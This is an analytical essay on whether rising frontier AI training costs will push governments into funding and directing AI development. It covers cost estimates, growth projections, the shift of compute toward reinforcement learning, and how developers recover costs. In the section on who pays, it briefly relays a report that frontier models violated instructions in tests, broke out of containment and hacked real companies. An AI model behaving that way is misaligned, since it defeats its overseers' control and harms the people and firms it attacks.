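# Whether rising training costs will turn commercial AI racing into state-backed racing

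## The argument that rising costs will bring states into the race

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or close to the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), all in the private sector. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and the cost of building a leading model has risen steeply from one generation to the next. Some observers expect this cost to exceed what private investors will pay, so that governments take over the funding and direct the few remaining developers. The commercial race would then become a state-backed race, with states rather than company owners deciding the pace and purpose of frontier development.

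### What a developer buys with compute

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of data. In later stages it attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model. Researchers run many smaller experiments beforehand to settle the design. Once the model is finished, the company runs it to answer users and carry out tasks, which the industry calls inference. Customers pay for inference, so a developer has to fund a training run well before the model earns anything.

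Experiments, training and inference all use compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips and, by extension, the chips, buildings and electricity that supply it. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also used compute to define the frontier, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. Their rule is a fair stand-in for ability only as long as ability rises with compute.

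So far, training costs have risen. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that performance improved in a regular way with the number of parameters and the amount of training data, a pattern they called scaling laws. More parameters and more data require more arithmetic, and therefore more chips or more time on the same chips. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first model on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and almost $200 million in 2023 on Gemini Ultra, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Compute may still grow a great deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations as a possible size for a training run by 2030, a further ten-thousandfold increase.

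Spending more on training brings diminishing returns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of its programs that pass their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. These numbers are long out of date, and actual pass rates had beaten them before CSET published, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. The shape of the curve still helps to explain the forecast that rising costs will bring states into the race. A developer has to multiply its spending to get the next improvement, and may think this worthwhile because, as CSET allowed, a small gain in performance can unlock a valuable capability. But the gains users found are evidence against the forecast, because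 they didn't require a larger training run. Scaling laws are also empirical observations, not laws of nature, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, and progress could stall for lack of compute, data, better algorithms or capital.

### Six premises

The simplest version of the argument is that rising costs will directly bring in the state. GIS Reports' *The trillion-dollar question for AI business models* lists among its main points that AI's infrastructure demands are escalating and require state involvement. *American AI if the boom is a bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether customer demand can finance trillion-dollar data centers for the next generation of models, citing the state's reaction to models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. It predicts that capability research will increasingly pass to governments or to secretive partnerships between governments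 and companies. In this version, the government's security concerns help cause the shortage of private money, whereas in the simpler version the shortage comes before the state's involvement.

Written out in full, the plain forecast has six premises:

1. The cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising steeply.
2. It will outgrow what private investors will pay.
3. The number of frontier developers will shrink.
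4. The survivors will turn to states rather than slow down or merge.
5. State money will bring state control.
6. Developers under state control will race for state ends.

The conclusion depends on each premise. If costs level off, company owners go on paying and nobody needs a new source of money. The same is true if costs keep rising but investors keep up. Investors have kept up so far. In November 2026, when many of them were uneasy about the cost of AI infrastructure, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). One share sale cannot refute the forecast, which is about later and larger costs, but it does show how large those costs would have to be to exceed what investors will fund.

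The argument perhaps depends least on the premise that the number of developers will shrink, since a rich state could fund several at once. But the premise still matters. If a dozen privately funded companies stayed close to the leaders, the race would remain largely commercial even after a government began funding one or two of them. Cottier and colleagues expect that on the present trend only the most well-funded organisations will be able to finance frontier models. That is a reason to expect fewer developers, but not yet a reason to expect states to enter the race, because the best-funded organisations in the field today are companies.

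Developers who run short of money can also train smaller models, merge, or rely on a richer firm instead of turning to a state. The cost of frontier training runs and chip clusters has already led all frontier companies into compute partnerships with hyperscalers, the largest cloud data center companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*. OpenAI's conduct in late 2025 is mixed evidence on whether developers will seek state support. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated the idea of government rescue funds and quickly withdrew it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the market should deal with the company's mistakes. But OpenAI was also asking the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. If costs grew beyond what the world's investors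 could afford, most governments would be unable to afford them too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers governments that want capable models of their own, describes a large and compounding cost, of which the training run is only the visible part.

If a state does pay for AI training, it will not necessarily control the companies it funds. American industrial policy shows that funding and control are often separate. In 2025 the US government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In U.S. Steel it bought no equity but obtained a "golden share", which gives it a veto over plant closures and other important decisions. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* compares the two deals. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* gives an older example, in which nineteenth-century subsidies let American railway companies turn public resources into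 private monopolies, and it took regulation to open the lines.

Even a developer under firm state control might not race, because the state could limit its pace or share the work with other states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a US-led partnership in which allies would pool funds and build joint infrastructure for frontier AI, either alongside national projects or in place of them. For states to race each other, something like the same chain also has to hold in a second country. If the United States took over its developers and no rival state did anything comparable, there would be a national project but no state-backed race.

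### What the chain adds up to

A conclusion that rests on six premises in a row is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a probability of 0.7 given that all the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.12,

or a little under one in eight. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, each premise would need a probability of about 0.89. The product also hides where the doubt lies. Five premises at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give 0.12 as well. A person who finds everything plausible except the turn to states will thus arrive at the same figure as a person who is mildly confident throughout, though quite different evidence would change their minds.

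A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each premise given that all the earlier ones hold. An appeal to the government for money looks unlikely in a month when Anthropic can raise more than $80 billion from the public, but much likelier if investors have already refused and three developers are left. Anyone who estimates each premise from today's conditions will tend to multiply numbers that are too small.

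The calculation covers only one route to state involvement. States may also get involved for reasons unrelated to the price of training, and the probability of that has to be added. If the cost chain has a probability of 0.12, and other causes would produce the same outcome in a fifth of the cases where the chain breaks, the total is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.2, or about 0.3. Forecasts of state involvement usually cover all causes in this way. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts the narrower question of whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their workshop report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, gives a central forecast of 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%, regardless of the reason for the project.

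### Reasons other than cost

Some of these other routes are already being discussed. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the US government. Altman argued that the public should share in the financial gains from AI, according to Ziady's summary of the report in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* describes a Senate bill that would go much further, requiring certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund that pays out to citizens. Giving away existing shares would not help a developer cover training costs, since it brings in no cash.

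Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that governments have their own motive, arguing that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. He thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a developer, but argues that nationalization starts with smaller steps such as equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and vetoes, and that by this broad definition it has begun. His conclusion depends heavily on that definition, because a government can own 5% of a company or buy its products for years without deciding how fast the company trains its next model.

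Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, written for the research institute RAND, start from the same observation as the forecast, that the most advanced models use exponentially increasing amounts of electricity and chips, and ask who might pay if the increase continues. They leave the question open and report two opposed views. Some people in the field think governments could unlock world-changing gains in productivity and well-being, along with the advantages of moving first, by coordinating national and global resources behind massive investment. Others think the private sector may well be able to raise the money needed. The RAND framework sets out plausible futures according to who pays for training, to help governments and companies consider when each way of funding is appropriate.

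The case for public money that Parker and colleagues report is more cautious than the six-premise chain, and it also does not require private investors to fail. A government could decide that AI matters too much to wait for the market and start paying while investors are still eager, in which case the argument would not need the claim that costs outgrow private money. Their framework also allows for costs to climb as steeply as anyone expects while companies go on meeting them. The record so far favours that outcome, since rising costs have gone together with a smaller role for the state. Ownership of the leading AI supercomputers has shifted from public bodies to companies, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives as the likely reason that the machines became economically important, which drew in private investment.

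### Why it matters who pays

Whoever pays for frontier development has a large say in whether it can slow down. This issue became pressing in 2026. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that frontier models violated their instructions during tests and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. Employees and leaders of the major developers also voiced concern about the pace of the work. A developer that takes time to find out why a model broke out of its test environment spends its backers' money while its competitors go on training.

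Private backers want a return. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that commercial incentives will affect how reliable and controllable deployed AI systems are. These incentives can improve safety, since customers have reason to avoid a product that ignores instructions, but they can also harm it, since delaying a release loses sales. A state could in principle accept the lost sales and delay the release. It could also order several developers to delay at once, which competing companies find hard to arrange among themselves.

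It is uncertain whether a state would use that power. President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China, and has chosen a voluntary arrangement, under which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, over a strict industry-wide mandate. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards fears of an AI takeover as overblown and considers capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Public opinion would not necessarily settle the matter either. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November 2026 midterm elections, cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Wiblin still expected the president, who opposes binding rules, to be able to veto a strong bill.

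## What it costs to train and develop a frontier model

The forecast of a state-backed race starts from the rising cost of a frontier model, but people use "cost" for at least four different sums. The largest can be twenty times the smallest for the same model, so a prediction that training will cost a billion dollars means little unless the reader knows which sum it refers to.

### Four measures of cost

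The amortised cost of the final training run is usually the lowest measure of a model's cost. It includes only the electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run, because the cluster, a large group of connected chips, is used for years. Cottier and colleagues put this cost at $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The price at cloud rental rates is what the same work would cost on rented chips, priced by the chip-hour (one chip working for one hour). These estimates were about twice as high as the amortised costs on average. Most large developers own their chips or negotiate private terms, so public rental prices overstate what they pay. The gap can be wider still for Google, which designs its own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each chip costs Google about $5,000, roughly half the price of comparable chips on the market. They put the amortised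 cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, while Stanford HAI's annual AI Index gives almost $200 million for the same model. The AI Index used rental prices, which probably explains much of the difference.

The cluster used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and across the models in the study the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost. The developer, or the cloud company behind it, has to find this money before training begins, so the purchase price is the best guide to who can enter the field.

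The full cost of developing a model includes experiments, failed attempts, testing and research staff pay, as well as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that, across four models, developers used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the compute used in development came to about $90 million of amortised hardware. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost for the four models, so GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. That fits Sam Altman's remark that training it had cost "more than" $100 million, which Meyer (2024) quotes in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*.

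### How the 2024 estimates were made

Developers rarely publish their costs, so Cottier and colleagues reconstructed them from the hardware. They took 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and collected 142 historical prices for 24 types of chip. They estimated the chip-hours for each model, then the price of each chip together with its share of the server and the network. Finally they let the hardware lose value at the pace at which new chips improve on old ones, so that it keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The cost of the hardware for one chip is then approximately

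value at the start of training × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. Suppose a chip costs $10,000, including its share of the server and network, and the run begins a year after it becomes available. It is then worth about $7,200. Ninety days of training, or 2,160 hours, use up about $570 of that, so the purchase price is more than seventeen times the amortised cost. Electricity comes on top, calculated from the power the chips draw, the data center's overhead for cooling and the industrial electricity price.

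On this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gives almost the same rate, 2.5. An earlier version of the study, summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered 45 models and also found 2.4. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips makes more difference, raising the rate to about three. The cost of those chips to Google is a guess because Google has never sold them.

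The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. An amortised figure can be wrong by a factor of three or four, or by five for models trained on Google's chips. Meta's engineers recorded a cost of $1.98 million for training OPT-175B, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method only $0.7 million. But an error that shifts every estimate by the same proportion does not change the growth rate. When Cottier and colleagues varied the assumed loss of value within its plausible range, the cost estimates changed by 10% to 15% and the growth rate hardly changed.

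On average, chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Over the whole development of a model, staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost if their shares in the company count as pay, and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4 because, although the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284, the hardware cost also rose, from $4 million to $90 million.

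### From the 2024 forecast to 2026

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4's $40 million and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They assumed costs would grow 2.4 times a year for nearly four years (40 million × 2.4<sup>3.8</sup>). Their forecast was cautious by industry standards. According to Meyer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025.

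The best later estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute behind much of the 2024 study, estimates that training it took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million. Rental prices and the amortised method gave the same figure, though they had differed by a factor of two in the 2024 study. That study's trend predicts about $310 million for July 2025. Grok 4's figure is higher, but the gap is well within the error of a single estimate. Epoch AI warns that its count of chip-hours relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

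Since then, public data has been sparse. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date. In data up to July 2026, the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But a chart of known costs goes flat when developers stop disclosing them, just as it would if spending stopped rising. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the largest known training run. No compute estimate appears to have been published for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not disclose the parameters or most technical details. A billion-dollar run may already have taken place without any outsider being able to confirm it.

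Company accounts give some indirect evidence of training costs. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at least an estimated $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that probably did not pay for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget of about $5 billion in 2024. The estimated share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

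If Anthropic's share lay in the same range, it spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on final training runs in those six months. This estimate uses a ratio from other companies and earlier years, and would cover every model Anthropic was training for release. It makes a billion-dollar run by 2027 plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that the 2024 study's multiplier for development is too low for today's largest companies. If final runs take a tenth of the budget, total spending is ten times their cost, compared with the study's median of 2.2 times. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because a company's research budget also pays for models it never releases and for work that may benefit several later models. Even so, the research budget is a better guide than the cost of a single run to what a company needs to stay at the frontier.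 Research budgets were already in the billions in 2024, when a single run cost a few hundred million at most.

*Sovereign by necessity?* cites the 2024 study for the claim that frontier costs multiply by between 2 and 3.5 every year, but the study's interval for its main estimate ends at 2.9. A rate of 3.5 appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as a separate, later figure for frontier language models since 2020. A cost figure for a 2026 or 2027 model is an extrapolation or an executive's remark unless it comes with an estimate of the chip-hours and their price.

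### Compounding

The difference between growth of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year has a large effect on costs after a few years. If a frontier run cost $100 million in 2024, a round number for illustration, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to 100 million × 2.4<sup>2</sup>, or about $0.58 billion, in 2026. The table extends this calculation to later years and other growth rates, including 2.0 and 2.9, the ends of the 2024 study's interval.

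| Growth per year | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $0.23 billion | $0.51 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2.0 times | $0.40 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2.4 times | $0.58 billion | $3.3 billion | $19 billion |
| 2.9 times | $0.84 billion | $7.1 billion | $59 billion |
| 3.5 times | $1.2 billion | $15 billion | $184 billion |

By 2030, the highest growth rate gives a cost about 160 times that of the lowest. Even within the study's own interval, the projected cost ranges from about $6 billion, which several companies could pay out of a year's revenue, to nearly $60 billion. A training run would reach $100 billion in about 2030 if costs grow 3.5 times a year, in 2032 at 2.4 times, and in 2041 at 1.5 times. The premise that costs will outgrow what private investors can fund therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody can measure well for the newest models.

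The faster rates cannot last indefinitely either. Meyer reports that in 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, had a median projection of $140 billion for the hardware cost of the most expensive model by 2030, which he called "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Meyer also reports that Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of compute, had warned that the hardware for one new model could in theory cost more than the entire output of the US economy by the mid-2030s. Heim argued that growth would hit a limit, since even 1% of national output would be a lot to spend on one run unless the model was very capable. An extrapolation like this is more useful for estimating the latest date by which cost growth must slow than for predicting what a run will cost.

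### Why spending rises while compute gets cheaper

AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips can also work with less precise numbers, which makes each operation cheaper, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits this change with an eightfold improvement. Better algorithms also lower costs, because they let a model reach the same ability with fewer operations.

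Developers use these savings to train larger models, not to train last year's model for less. Compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.49, the yearly gain from chips, gives about 3.4, close to Epoch AI's estimate that training costs rise 3.5 times a year. This calculation leaves out better algorithms because they change what a developer gets for its compute, not the price of that compute. Better algorithms can even encourage more spending, because making each operation more productive makes a larger run a better investment, as long as rivals are improving their models and customers will pay for the best one.

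Growth in training compute may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the share of new chips they need will roughly double each year, unless runs last longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by training on more chips at once, but the purchase price of the cluster would then rise faster than the amortised cost of the run.

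### The price of the cluster

In the 2024 study, the cost of buying the hardware for a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about as fast as the amortised cost. Gemini Ultra, the most power-hungry model in the study, needed an estimated 35 megawatts, and Cottier and colleagues projected that a single run would draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in 2028. Data centers of that size already exist. One in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest known in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice that by January 2028.

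A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The up-front cost is nearly fifty times the estimated price of GPT-4's hardware, though it includes the building and power equipment, which the 2024 study left out. If one training run occupied the whole site for three months, depreciation at the study's rate would come to about $3 billion. This is probably an overestimate, since buildings lose value more slowly than chips. Developers also divide large sites between training and serving customers, so a $38 billion data center does not imply a $3 billion training run.

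*Domestic frontier AI regulation* considers a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations possible by 2030. That would be 400 times the size of Grok 4, and the paper estimates that the data center would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the run itself would cost about $196 billion. If chips keep improving by 49% a year for five years, that falls to about $27 billion, not far from the $19 billion in the table. A private company might conceivably pay for such a run from its revenue, but somebody would first have to finance a cluster costing perhaps ten times as much.

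## The move of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

The owner of a gigawatt cluster can use the same chips to pretrain a model, improve it by reinforcement learning, or run it for customers. Until late 2024, pretraining took up nearly all the compute in a final training run. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning and inference. This shift affects the forecast of a state-backed race because customers pay for some inference as they use it, whereas somebody has to finance training before there is anything to sell.

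### Three uses of the same chips

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The part that has grown most is reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's attempts at a problem and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The model has to run to produce these attempts, just as it does when it answers a user. The computation in reinforcement learning is therefore largely inference, although no customer pays for it.

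Reinforcement learning also increased the compute that models use after release. The reasoning models that developers began to build with it in 2024 write out long reasoning before they answer. If an ordinary model answers in 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a reasoning model writes 20,000, the second answer costs forty times as much at the same price per token. Demand is also growing. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year each in September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Cheaper inference offsets part of this growth. Anthropic claims that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

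### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning changed the cost of a final run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Before that, each full generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pretraining to continue that pattern. That is twice the estimate for all of Grok 4's training, and would have cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation.

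Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to higher marginal returns on post-training spending. Most earlier language models had used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling the small post-training budget improved a model at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

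Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to combine the new techniques with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Developers have to test reinforcement learning at each new scale, and tests on larger models take longer and use more compute. They also need many good problems for the model to practise on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

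The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press projections. GPT-5 therefore probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. A rival that already knew the training method could have trained a similar model cheaply, because it would not have had to pay for the experiments OpenAI ran to find that method.

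Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget would grow to $200 million in eight months and $2 billion in a year. Tripling a $2 million budget adds only $4 million to the cost of a model, which is small compared with the cost of pretraining, but tripling a $200 million budget adds $400 million. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or practice problems. Outsiders cannot check this without figures that OpenAI does not disclose.

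### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic. In a series of essays on AI and compute, he argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model, and that the easy gains came from starting with a tiny budget.

His argument about efficiency concerns information. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single verdict, right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

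−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when p is one half, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. As developers train models on longer tasks, the compute behind each verdict grows but the information in it does not. The obvious objection is that bits differ in value. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is useless for solving a hard problem, whereas the verdict is about exactly the ability that the developer wants.

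Ord also compared the returns to reinforcement learning and inference using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising with reinforcement learning compute and, separately, with compute per answer. Ord inferred from the slopes that reinforcement learning compute had to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same improvement, so a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would match a hundredfold increase in compute per answer. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is affordable only if the starting amount is very small.

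If he is right, further progress will depend more on letting models compute for longer when they are used. Developers would spend less before release and more on each answer, and customers would bear more of the cost. The first systems with some new ability could also be so expensive to run that their owner could afford only a few copies.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning cannot go on growing at its early pace. But it thinks developers moved away from larger pretraining runs because reinforcement learning temporarily gave better returns, and that they will go back to larger runs once that advantage has gone. Others who doubt Ord's conclusion argue that the returns to pretraining have not become much worse. The GPT-5 episode fits both views, since it shows only which investment was better in 2025. Ord's slopes come from one company's early results on one test, on which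 no model can score above 100%, so they are weak evidence about methods that developers have had two years to improve.

The disagreement matters less to the cost of staying at the frontier than it may appear, because slower growth in final training runs would not necessarily reduce that cost. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Research budgets rose by billions of dollars over the same period.

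### What developers spend on each use

The most complete breakdown for OpenAI covers 2024, when it rented nearly all its compute. Epoch AI used press reports for the company's total compute spending and estimated the cost, at cloud prices, of training the models OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It counted a training run as final only if it produced a released model, and grouped preparatory runs with other research. Final runs accounted for only a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research compute. Epoch AI attributes the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. Inference accounted for about a quarter of all compute spending, which implies a little under $2 billion.

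Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market debut in November 2026 is the best source on the division of compute since then. Tom's Hardware used the accounts in the prospectus to work out limits on the division, which is not stated directly.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | about $6.7 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
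| Research, training and internal use | about $5 billion | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Serving paying customers | about a quarter, including free users | at most $1.02 billion (44%) | at most $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access | counted above | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion |

Anthropic's spending on compute for customers more than doubled, but its spending on compute for research, training and internal use grew about fivefold. The share of compute that served paying customers therefore fell while revenue rose fourteenfold. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish report relaying the Financial Times, gives a similar share of about 25%. More of the chips' work may well be inference, but much of that inference takes place inside the company, so the usual description of compute moving "from training to inference" is misleading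 here.

The podcaster Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, thinks OpenAI's inference share has instead risen since 2024, to about half or more. This is a guess, and Anthropic's accounts show that the same cannot be assumed of the whole industry. He also argues that developers would resist such a change because sales help persuade investors to pay for larger models. A developer that used most of its compute to serve customers would in effect be admitting that a better model was no longer worth the money, and its business would come to resemble an ordinary cloud provider's.

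Anthropic's situation in 2026 supports him on this point. The company said that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute, yet it used about two-thirds of its compute for purposes other than serving customers. It could presumably have sold more by doing less research. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company manages its chips as a single pool and assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Management therefore decides how to divide compute in any half-year, and could change the division faster than the company could build a data center.

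### Recovering the cost of a model

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether ten people use the model or a hundred million. Serving customers is closer to a variable cost, because each answer needs a little more compute and usually brings in a little more revenue. Investors can finance spending on serving with more confidence, since the customers already exist.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model, including the experiments behind it, and sells access at a 50% margin. Margin here means the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. For every dollar of sales, 50 cents pays for inference and 50 cents remains to recover the $5 billion. If R is the revenue needed, then

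0.5 × R = $5 billion, so R = $10 billion.

The model has to earn about $10 billion before its successor replaces it, because customers tend to move to the newer model and the developer cannot sell the old one to anyone else. That means bringing in about $830 million a month if the successor arrives after a year, or $1.7 billion a month if it arrives after six months.

The result depends heavily on the margin. The 12%, 66% and 85% margins in the table are Tom's Hardware's estimates for Anthropic. The 12% is for the first half of 2025. The other two are for the first half of 2026, 66% with partner fees and marketing counted as costs and 85% without them.

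| Margin | Revenue needed to recover $5 billion | Per month, replaced after 12 months | Per month, replaced after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $41.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $0.83 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 66% | $7.6 billion | $0.63 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 85% | $5.9 billion | $0.49 billion | $0.98 billion |

A company with a negative margin cannot become profitable by selling more, because each sale adds to its loss. Anthropic's margin was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). The company then hoped to reach 77% by 2028. It appears to have passed that in the first half of 2026, though costs may be counted slightly differently in the two figures.

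High margins also let a developer cover its compute bill while using little of its compute to serve customers. If revenue exactly covers the compute bill, the share of compute spent on serving is one minus the margin, which is half at a 50% margin and 15% at an 85% margin. A share of about a quarter therefore doesn't show that Anthropic can't afford its research. If a price war forced developers to halve their prices, an 85% margin would fall to 70% and a 50% margin would fall to zero.

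Recovering the cost of one model does not pay for the next. If the successor costs 2.4 times as much, in line with the trend in final runs up to 2023, the developer needs $12 billion. To cover both models at a 50% margin, the first would have to bring in $34 billion in revenue. Investors have to supply any shortfall. The forecast's claim that costs will outgrow private money therefore depends on how fast the fixed cost grows compared with the revenue left after serving customers.

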